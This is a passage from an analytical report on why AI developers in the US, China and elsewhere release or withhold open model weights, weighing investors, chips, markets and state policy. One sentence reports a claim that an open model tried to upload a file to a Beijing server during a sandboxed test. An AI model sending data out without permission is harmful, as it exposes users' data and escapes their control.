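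| Weights released | November 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Custom | Apache 2.0 |
| Total weights | 594 billion | About 1 trillion | 501 billion |
| Artificial Analysis index (leader: 59) | 31 | 26 | 18 |
| Amazon's private coding tasks (Opus 5.5: 85.3) | 51.3 | 39.4 | 26.4 |
| Rough distance behind the frontier | 7–10 months | 7–10 months | A year or slightly more |

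The distances from the frontier come from the same rough method as the earlier list of developers. Inkling 2 Small would make Thinking Machines the sixteenth developer within twelve months of the frontier. Canada's Cohere and the American startup Arcee AI have also published weights, but neither was in that group.

All three challengers look much closer to the leaders on some tests. On GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks, Amazon lists Inkling 2 Small at 88.4, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 87.5. But on Amazon's longest tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.9 and all three challengers scored below 8.

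Developers' own claims need similar care. Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and reported 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 40% for GLM-5.3. Amazon's runs put GLM-5.3 ahead, 36.9% to 30.1%. Mistral also led open models on another coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, with 19.7%. A week later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported 25.4% for the lab's own model on that test.

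#### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in 2025. The company earns money from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the model was not the strongest available, open or closed, and recommends it as a base for customisation. Willison also considered it a strong starting point for Tinker users rather than a frontier model.

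According to published figures, Inkling has 41 billion active weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its first stage of training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the prices assumed earlier, that is roughly $15 million in chip rental, excluding experiments, later training and salaries. This is a large sum to spend on a model whose weights are given away, but much less than a leading closed model costs to develop.

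Open weights help a fine-tuning business because companies that spend months adapting a model want to know they can take the result elsewhere. Tinker's customers can download their tuned versions of Inkling 2 Small now that its weights are public, so Thinking Machines can charge for the training without locking them in.

The company at first offered Inkling 2 Small only on Tinker and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. By 1 December Amazon was listing it among open-weight models. Axios warned in July that the openness of the first Inkling didn't guarantee that later models would be open. The name "Small" suggests that a bigger Inkling 2 may follow, and publishing its weights would be a stronger sign that the company intends to keep releasing them.

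#### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in March 2024. In *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026), Antonoglou hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later in 2026. FutureSearch notes that the company had missed its early-2026 targets by the time Beam came out.

Beam's index score ranked it 11th of the 12 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis listed, according to FutureSearch, which gave Reflection a 5% chance of having the best open-weight model at any point before 2028. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored close to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had since replaced. Reflection did not fall short for lack of chips. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement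 learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Reflection now pitches Beam on cost. During training, it penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens, so Beam should need less computing to finish a task. Marshall points out that Reflection's comparison chart leaves out DeepSeek, which is known for efficiency.

Reflection also sells to the American government, and in May 2026 it agreed to supply models to the Departments of Energy and War. These customers can't easily use Chinese models, so Reflection avoids its toughest competition there. It also runs a hosted service, which was free during a public test. Partners such as Baseten set their own prices for Beam.

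### What investors want from a release

Investors can push a startup toward releasing its weights or toward keeping them closed. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, Mistral and Thinking Machines, and it gains from free models because running them requires chips. Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed Mistral and Thinking Machines, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, as did Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Reflection. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines are not among the signatories. Having an investor that favors open weights doesn't ensure that a company will release its flagship model's weights, since Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, which keeps its flagship closed.

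An investor can also influence weight releases by contract, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. When the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, they announced that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which they did not publish. The wording implies that the earlier agreement had restricted such releases, although OpenAI had released gpt-oss two months before, presumably with Microsoft's consent. OpenAI's freedom to release weights may therefore have depended partly on Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud.

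Preparing for a stock-market listing probably makes OpenAI even less likely to release a flagship model's weights. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of the company's safety and alignment work, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). But preparations continued. TMTPost's *OpenAI：糟了，我成北美大豆包了* cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December about an internal memo in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to put work that brings in revenue soon ahead of user growth while the company got ready to list. Giving away a flagship does the opposite, since it wins users at the expense of revenue. OpenAI could still afford a small release like gpt-oss.

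FutureSearch estimates that Reflection, which develops open models, pays SpaceX about $150 million a month to rent chips. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The roughly $2 billion that Reflection had raised by February would cover only about 13 months of rent. SpaceX also owns a closed-model developer that competes with Reflection.

Investors valued Reflection at $25 billion in April 2026, so they presumably expect it to earn billions a year eventually. In the worked example, a company that sells model access stops benefiting from releasing the weights when its revenue reaches about $333 million. Reflection could stay open beyond that point if most of its income came from government contracts, support and private installations, which releasing the weights would hardly reduce. If most of it came from hosted access, investors would have good reason to ask for a closed model.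 Neither Reflection nor Thinking Machines has sold models long enough to show whether it would stay open.

### Does a public mission lead to openness?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures meant to keep profit from being the only goal. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a *public-benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's board and held about 26% of its shares at the time of the change. Anthropic has been a public-benefit corporation since it began in 2021, and a trust whose members own no shares elects part of its board.

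Neither structure has produced a flagship model with open weights. OpenAI was most open until 2019, while it was a nonprofit without investors. It then set up a profit-making arm and withheld the weights of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, though the same nonprofit stayed in charge. Models also became more capable and more expensive to train over those years, so investors may not have been the only reason for the change.

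The stated missions of OpenAI and Anthropic leave room for secrecy. OpenAI's 2018 charter expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later made public, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science", because "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. That reading is debatable, but it makes it hard to argue that a closed model plainly violates the mission. Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, is just as flexible.

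Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a sizeable stake (generally at least 2%) can sue to make directors weigh the public benefit. An outside researcher who wants the weights of an old Claude model has no such right, and large shareholders are unlikely to want them published.

Critics can still appeal to a company's mission. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) describes OpenAI as under pressure to share its work in the spirit of its nonprofit origins. But competition explains the timing better, because that pressure had existed for years before gpt-oss, and Altman changed his tone days after DeepSeek released R1.

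The other startups don't show a clear link between public-benefit status and releasing weights either. Thinking Machines, a public-benefit corporation, releases the weights of its best models, but Mistral, an ordinary French company, does too. xAI was a public-benefit corporation when it released Grok-1, gave up that status by May 2024, and released Grok 2 afterwards. The second release was slower and had a more restrictive licence, but xAI also had more to sell by then, which may explain the difference, and Musk controlled the company both times.

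## Chinese labs

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have all published the weights of flagship models, and all four did so again in 2026. China's largest technology companies are more selective. Alibaba published the weights of a top-tier model for the first time in August 2026, then withheld those of its successor in November. Baidu and Tencent have published some large models while selling better ones, and ByteDance has published only smaller models.

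| Developer | Ownership | What it has done with its best models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Funded by a hedge fund | Published them from 2023 to V4 Pro in August 2026 |
| Moonshot | Startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors | Published them since Kimi K2 in July 2025 |
| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong | Published them from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3, then launched GLM-5.4 by subscription |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | Published them since January 2025, lately with limits on commercial use |
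| Alibaba | Listed | Kept its Max tier closed, except for Qwen3.8-Max |
| Baidu | Listed | Published Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, kept Ernie 5.0 closed |
| Tencent | Listed | Sold its flagship only through its cloud as of April 2026 |
| ByteDance | Private | Kept its flagships closed |

### The independent labs

Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024, V3 that December, R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025. The official version of V4 Pro followed in August 2026. According to Lv, it scored 62.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 12.8 for the preview. DeepSeek did not reserve this improvement for paying customers.

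*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites a speculative valuation of about $15 billion for DeepSeek, with estimates ranging from $1 billion to $150 billion. Because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, Liang didn't have to promise outside investors a return on each model. Release policy at DeepSeek, as at Meta, depends heavily on one person. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that open source was more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that it helped attract talent.

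Moonshot ran a chatbot for more than a year before releasing its first notable weights, those of the small model Moonlight, in February 2025. It released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K2, that July. It has since released the weights of each new flagship, though it sold access to Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro for a short time first.

Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, published small models for years and switched to publishing its best ones with GLM-4.5 in July 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was clearly a flagship. It was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026).

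Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 through its paid GLM Coding Plan, with the weights to follow, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Zhipu also released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in late August, after testing it anonymously as Ox Alpha.

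Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, again through the Coding Plan (TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026)). Zhipu calls it a flagship (罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026)). The model runs one set of layers several times, which Zhipu says gives it the ability of a model with two to three trillion weights. Zhipu may still release the weights, since GLM-5.3 also started out on subscription.

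MiniMax published its first large open-weight model in mid-January 2025, days before DeepSeek released R1. Its 2026 licences restricted commercial use, but people could still download the weights.

### The giants

Alibaba is the hardest to classify because it has published more models than almost anyone while usually keeping the best one.

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, up to 235 billion weights | April 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
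| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Open weights |
| Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open weights |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

Alibaba's November decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max was a smaller break with its past practice than *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) suggests by contrasting the model with earlier Qwen flagships. According to Lv, Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max-tier model whose weights Alibaba had published. Alibaba had usually kept its Max models closed and released smaller ones, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that it promised to release smaller versions of Qwen4 soon.

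Baidu's chief executive had been one of the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. It then kept Ernie 5.0 closed. Tencent published the weights of one large model, Hunyuan-Large, in November 2024, but ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published in April 2026, describes its flagship Hunyuan models as closed.

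ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed but has released the weights of at least one other model. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times in April 2026 that the company "has always kept its models closed", but *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 came from ByteDance. ByteDance built it, a video-captioning model with about seven billion weights, by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's models.

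Three other Chinese companies whose models are within about a year of the frontier have released the weights of large models. The startup StepFun released Step-3 in July 2025, the payments company Ant Group released Ling-1T in October, and the phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December. Many Chinese companies publish weights, but the largest tend to hold back their best models.

### Too few chips to serve the world

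American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since October 2022. Developers need chips to train a model and more chips to run it for customers. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It went ahead with plans to publish the weights a week later.

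This makes sense for a company that is short of chips. In the earlier worked example, a developer lost money on a release because paying customers moved to other hosts. If a developer already has more customers than it can serve, new ones replace those who leave, and the loss may be close to zero. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that a release also lets a lab use computing capacity that other companies have built. He thinks limited chips make open weights more attractive but don't fully explain why labs release them.

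China invests less in AI than American companies do, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. A separate estimate put Chinese spending at $98 billion.

A chip shortage is a good reason for a Chinese lab to want outside hosts, but a weaker reason to let everyone download its model. A developer can run its model on other companies' chips without releasing the weights to the public, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A Chinese lab could try the same with foreign hosts, or it could raise its prices until demand matched its capacity.

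### Foreign distrust of Chinese hosting

A European bank may refuse to send customer data to servers in Beijing but agree to run a Chinese model on its own machines. In Yicai's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), the lawyer Gu Zhaoqin calls data compliance a major obstacle for Chinese developers abroad. The article also cites a venture investor as saying that Fireworks AI, which offers Chinese open models to large companies, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks also hosts models from other countries, so that figure is not limited to Chinese models.

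Fireworks' revenue suggests that offering downloads avoids some of the distrust, but also that other companies collect much of the money. Some buyers also distrust the weights themselves. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere said in October 2026 that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Customers can block such a connection on their own computers, but only if they know to look for it.

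Distrust may also help explain the difference between the labs and the giants, because it matters most to developers that want foreign business. Tencent and Baidu put their best models into products for the Chinese market, where restrictions on Western models protect them from some competition.

### A weak home market and scarce capital

Chinese customers have a reputation for not paying for software, and both Luong and Thorbecke link this to the spread of open models. If a closed model would bring in little money, its developer gives up little revenue by releasing the weights. Luong says the government subsidises the use of AI models partly to overcome this reluctance to pay.

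Chinese customers' reputation for being unwilling to pay may be out of date for AI. ChinaTalk cites an Anthropic estimate that cutting off Chinese users cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Zhipu sells its Coding Plan for a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium tiers, according to *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). Price may be the main obstacle for many Chinese customers, rather than an unwillingness to pay at all.

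A startup short of capital could release a strong model's weights to attract investors, talent and customers, or keep them closed because it needs revenue sooner than a rival with rich backers. In April 2026, ChinaTalk cited this need for revenue to explain why Alibaba and Zhipu were keeping new models closed. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI.

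Thorbecke expected stock-market listings to add to the pressure to stop releasing weights, since Zhipu and MiniMax now have public shareholders to satisfy. However, Zhipu's shares jumped in June after it published GLM-5.2, so investors don't clearly favour closing. They may have liked the model's quality rather than the free download, but they evidently didn't regard the release as a disaster.

MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading in January 2026, after an offering that raised $619 million. Luong takes this as confidence in the commercial potential of open models. The rise is weak evidence of this, because MiniMax also has video and companion apps that could have attracted investors.

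Zhipu has released the weights of its flagship models more often than Alibaba has, even though Alibaba, which was worth about $380 billion in December 2025, could more easily afford to.

### Engineers' norms and the example of DeepSeek

Researchers at Chinese labs gain standing abroad by publishing their models, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that many of these researchers also believe wide access helps the field advance. Liang clearly expresses this belief in his interview, and he has the power to act on it. ChinaTalk, though sceptical about the business case, agrees that Chinese AI has real idealists.

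Norms have less effect when managers disagree with them. OpenAI's early staff included people with similar beliefs, and the company closed its models anyway. Alibaba reorganised its AI research team before the spring closures, which could have weakened the engineers' influence. But the company published the weights of a Max-tier model a few months later, so the reorganisation can't have permanently ended open releases.

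DeepSeek's success gave other companies a commercial reason to follow these norms. Moonshot released Moonlight a month after R1 and its flagship model five months later. Baidu stopped defending closed models in June 2025. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, some of the pressure to release models came from the success of permissively licensed ones.

DeepSeek did not start the practice of releasing open models, though. Luong, using Epoch AI's database, finds that China had more open models than closed ones as early as 2023, when DeepSeek was new and little known. Alibaba and Zhipu were already publishing open models that year. DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in which models companies published, since several published small models before R1 and their flagships only after it.

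The effect may fade as open releases become common. R1 drew worldwide attention partly because people did not expect it. ChinaTalk argued that by spring 2026 the novelty had worn off, and the other labs still had to pay for their chips.

### What the state has said and what it has paid for

Chinese leaders have praised open source for years. The government's 2017 AI plan, the 2021 Five-Year Plan and an August 2025 initiative to spread AI through the economy all encouraged it. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan outline, approved in March 2026, includes a line on promoting "open-source system construction" and improving how open source operates, but ChinaTalk points out that the line doesn't explicitly connect it to AI. Party newspapers also use the phrase as a metaphor for China's approach to development, without referring to software.

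In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He pledged China's commitment to open-source models and to AI as an "international public good", according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026). Lim and Wen note that Chinese developers' openness suits this diplomacy but did not necessarily come from a geopolitical plan.

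In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading the speech as unconditional support. Xi called for security and control as well as openness, and the wording on open source goes back to the 2017 plan, which predates large language models. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reports that analysts also warn that regulation could shift as the models get stronger.

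The known spending is more modest than the statements, and much of it would help closed models too:

- Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.
- Government subsidies lower the price that customers pay to use AI models.
- Authorities in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI.
- State entities were among Zhipu's early investors.
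- Public money has paid for research, education and computing centres.

Only the local investments in open-source AI clearly reward openness, and these "millions" are small compared with the cost of a leading model. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the state has mostly created favourable conditions rather than paid labs to publish. They found little or no direct state support behind DeepSeek's success.

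ChinaTalk and Luong draw very different conclusions from this record. ChinaTalk says that money for open-source development "hasn't materialized", and that the state has put hundreds of billions into chip hardware but is only starting to support AI labs. Luong's March 2026 paper, published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a deliberate strategy in which open models spread through Chinese factories and produce data that improves later models, so that China can lead in practical uses even with fewer chips. The paper's summary says China has gone "all in" on open source, though Luong also calls it an open question whether China chose this course or adapted to necessity.

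Luong cites the number of models as evidence that state support worked. Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, more than tenfold, while American ones rose from 213 to 622, less than threefold. But the United States added more open models than China did, 409 compared with 305. China's growth rate was higher partly because it started from a low base, and ChatGPT's success would have led Chinese companies to build more models under almost any policy.

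ChinaTalk has the better evidence on money, because the payments Luong lists don't depend much on whether a developer publishes its weights. Luong's account better explains why the government has let releases continue. Webster points out that Beijing could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not. Chinese developers need official permission to release open models, but closed Chinese models have the same permission.

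### What the labs got in return

Chinese developers' models are widely used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025.

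China leads the United States in downloads on every count, sometimes narrowly, but its share depends heavily on what is counted. Lambert and Brand's totals work out to 56% of downloads for China and 35% for the United States. A report by Hugging Face (2026) from that spring puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the past year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, counting only popular new models in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues count all downloads from the site between August 2024 and August 2025, which lowers the shares to 17.1% and 15.8% because older models and models by individual users make up much of the total.

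Alibaba's Qwen models have received most of this attention, with 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total in Lambert and Brand's data. Qwen is also by far the most common base for *derivatives*, the modified versions that other people build and upload. In February 2026, 70% of all new derivatives were based on Chinese models, and 69% were based on Qwen. Very few were based on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax.

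These figures mostly measure small models. Six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Models with less than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Automated software tests also download small models repeatedly, while a company may download a large model once and serve millions of people with it.

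Usage data is therefore a better guide to what the independent labs gained. Among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%. Yicai reports that by 11 October Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 24 consecutive weeks. OpenRouter's customers can choose models by price more easily than most companies can, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the wider market.

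Products built on Chinese weights are another sign of adoption. The American coding startup Cursor revealed in March 2026 that it had based its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen. Thorbecke reports a venture capitalist's rough estimate that, among startups that use open models and pitch to the investor's firm, 80% use Chinese base models. This widely repeated figure needs care, because Luong cites it as covering American startups in general.

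An investor told Yicai that Chinese developers' sales are growing quickly but are unlikely to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's soon. Alibaba hopes that users of its free models will buy its cloud services. DeepSeek and Zhipu don't have their own large clouds, so they have relied more on installing models for clients. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had integrated DeepSeek models by March 2025.

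### Three turns in 2026

In spring 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, and Zhipu withheld those of GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk interpreted this as the start of a general retreat from open weights and argued that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the business reality for other labs. GLM-5-Turbo was limited evidence of a retreat, since it was a variant of GLM-5, whose weights Zhipu had published in February.

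In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on the same day that DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which people could use only through its own cloud and apps. The table compares these decisions with those we would expect under each proposed cause.

| Cause | Spring closures | August release | November closure |
|---|---|---|---|
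| Too few chips | Missed | Fits | Partly fits |
| Foreign distrust of Chinese hosting | Missed | Fits | Missed |
| Weak home market | Missed | Fits | Missed |
| Scarce capital, as a need for revenue | Fits | Missed | Fits |
| Engineers' norms | Missed | Fits | Missed |
| DeepSeek's example | Partly fits | Fits | Missed |
| State encouragement | Missed | Fits | Missed |

Most of these causes changed little during the year, so they would explain steady openness but not why Alibaba changed course twice. The August release is consistent with nearly all of them, which makes it poor evidence for any one. ChinaTalk's explanation accounts better for the closures but doesn't fully explain the August release, because Alibaba still needed revenue that summer.

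DeepSeek's example partly explains what happened in the spring, because its influence may have been fading before V4. The chip explanation partly accounts for what happened in November, because Qwen4-Max takes less computing to run. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that it uses 71 billion weights at a time instead of 95 billion, and 24–35% fewer tokens per task on Alibaba's own test of office work. Together, these changes would roughly halve the computing needed for a task, so Alibaba could serve about twice as many customers with the same chips and would need outside hosts less.

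Competition is a likely reason for the August release. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, and DeepSeek was about to publish V4 Pro. A developer loses less by publishing a model when others offer alternatives, as in the worked example. But competition was just as strong in November. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before Qwen4-Max came out, and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 48.5 for Qwen4-Max.

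Alibaba may have withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max because it thought it finally had a model worth selling exclusively. It said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, though the model came first on only 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published. Alibaba also charged 25% less for input text than it had for Qwen3.8-Max, so withholding the weights did not free it from price competition.

Safety and regulation are less convincing reasons. Alibaba removed data meant to build attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training, but Moonshot did the same for K3.1 Pro and still published the model's weights. It published them after China drafted new export controls on AI technology in October, so the draft did not stop releases in general.

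A simpler explanation is that Alibaba normally keeps its best model closed and made an exception in August. Publishing the smaller Qwen models already gives it most of the downloads and derivatives, so adding a 2.4-trillion-weight model that few people can run gains it little reach. Thorbecke's forecast in April that Chinese companies would mix open and closed releases describes Alibaba's year better than a general retreat from openness or a national commitment to it.

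Comparing companies is more informative than tracking Alibaba's changes over time. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance all own large clouds and popular apps through which they can sell a closed model, and they usually keep their best models closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have no comparable clouds, and all four have published the weights of their flagship models. All eight companies operate under the same government and in the same home market. But the first four are also bigger and older, so cloud ownership may not be why they keep their best models closed. Amazon also published Ergo despite owning a larger cloud than any of them.

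If Zhipu never releases the weights of GLM-5.4, that would count against this explanation, because Zhipu has no large cloud of its own. It would suggest that a loyal subscriber base the size of the Coding Plan's, perhaps a few hundred thousand people, can be enough to make an independent lab keep its flagship model closed.

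## State research institutes and nonprofits

State institutes and nonprofits release the weights of almost every language model they finish, often with the data and code, but they have far less computing power than the companies. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi probably came closest to the frontier in September 2023, when it released Falcon 180B about six months behind the best closed model. The institute has since turned to much smaller models.

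The table lists each main developer's largest model trained from scratch. The compute figures are estimates based on model size and training data. The distances are even rougher because they are based on which closed model of the time had similar ability.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Behind the frontier at release | Main sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 6 × 10²² | About 20 months | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
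| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 4 × 10²³ | About 2 years | French state |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 6 months | Abu Dhabi government |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public consortium | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 2 years | Swiss state |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | November 2025 | 1 × 10²⁴ | More than a year | Paul Allen's estate, US government, Nvidia |
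| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | September 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | A year or slightly more | Abu Dhabi government |
| Marin 535B | Open Athena | First training stage ended November 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Huang family foundation |

### What became of Falcon

Abu Dhabi's government set up the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020 and funds it through a research council. The institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Hugging Face placed the model somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falcon 180B came out 176 days after GPT-4, almost the same lag as Amazon's Ergo had in 2026. The institute also published 600 billion tokens of the web text it had collected for its models.

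In June 2024 Cottier and colleagues still named Meta and the institute as the developers of the largest downloadable models. A month later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, trained with ten times as much compute as Falcon 180B, and the institute did not try to match it. The models in the institute's Falcon-H1 series, released in May 2025, have at most 34 billion weights and were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, so each took at most 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as Falcon 180B. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 25-fold, from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

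In October 2026 the institute released Falcon-Emirati, a model with 7 billion weights for the Emirati dialect of Arabic, according to الاتحاد's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). The model may be a sensible use of public money, because no frontier developer has much reason to build one like it. But the institute is no longer a candidate to release near-frontier weights.

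Abu Dhabi's strongest public model now comes from the university MBZUAI. Its Institute of Foundation Models was founded in May 2025 and operates in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026). In September 2026 the institute released six models called K2-Horizon, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The largest has 375 billion weights and uses about 24 billion of them at a time.

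According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the weights came with 380 checkpoints (copies saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The data arrived late, and KIberblick noted the day after the launch that it was still missing. The institute provides programs that can regenerate the data for the later stages of training.

The largest model, K2 Horizon 375B, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). By the end of October, on a harder version of the index, it scored 18, while the leading model scored 59. It did better in MBZUAI's own comparison with four open-weight rivals, ranking first or second on most agent and coding tests, but that comparison did not include Kimi K3, the best open-weight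 model at the time.

### The Swiss and Chinese institutes

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models as "open and compliant" in its subtitle. The team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text was collected before the opt-out. The training data covers more than a thousand languages, and the team published the weights, training code, checkpoints and the means to rebuild the data.

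China's two best-known state-backed institutes became prominent before its startups did. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0 in June 2021, with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. The model used only some of them at a time, so the total overstates its lead. Tang Jie, the project's leader, had also co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot. The academy has since published the Aquila language models, with up to 70 billion weights, and widely used software for searching text. The United States put the academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which makes it harder for the academy to get good chips.

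Shanghai AI Laboratory has remained more focused on large models, partly by building on a company's weights. It made Intern-S1, released in July 2025, by training Alibaba's 235-billion-weight Qwen3 on another 5 trillion tokens, half of them scientific. In February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion weights. Building on Alibaba's weights is a cheap way to make a strong scientific model, but it depends on Alibaba continuing to publish them, so it is weak evidence that the laboratory could reach the frontier by itself.

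### Nonprofits and volunteers

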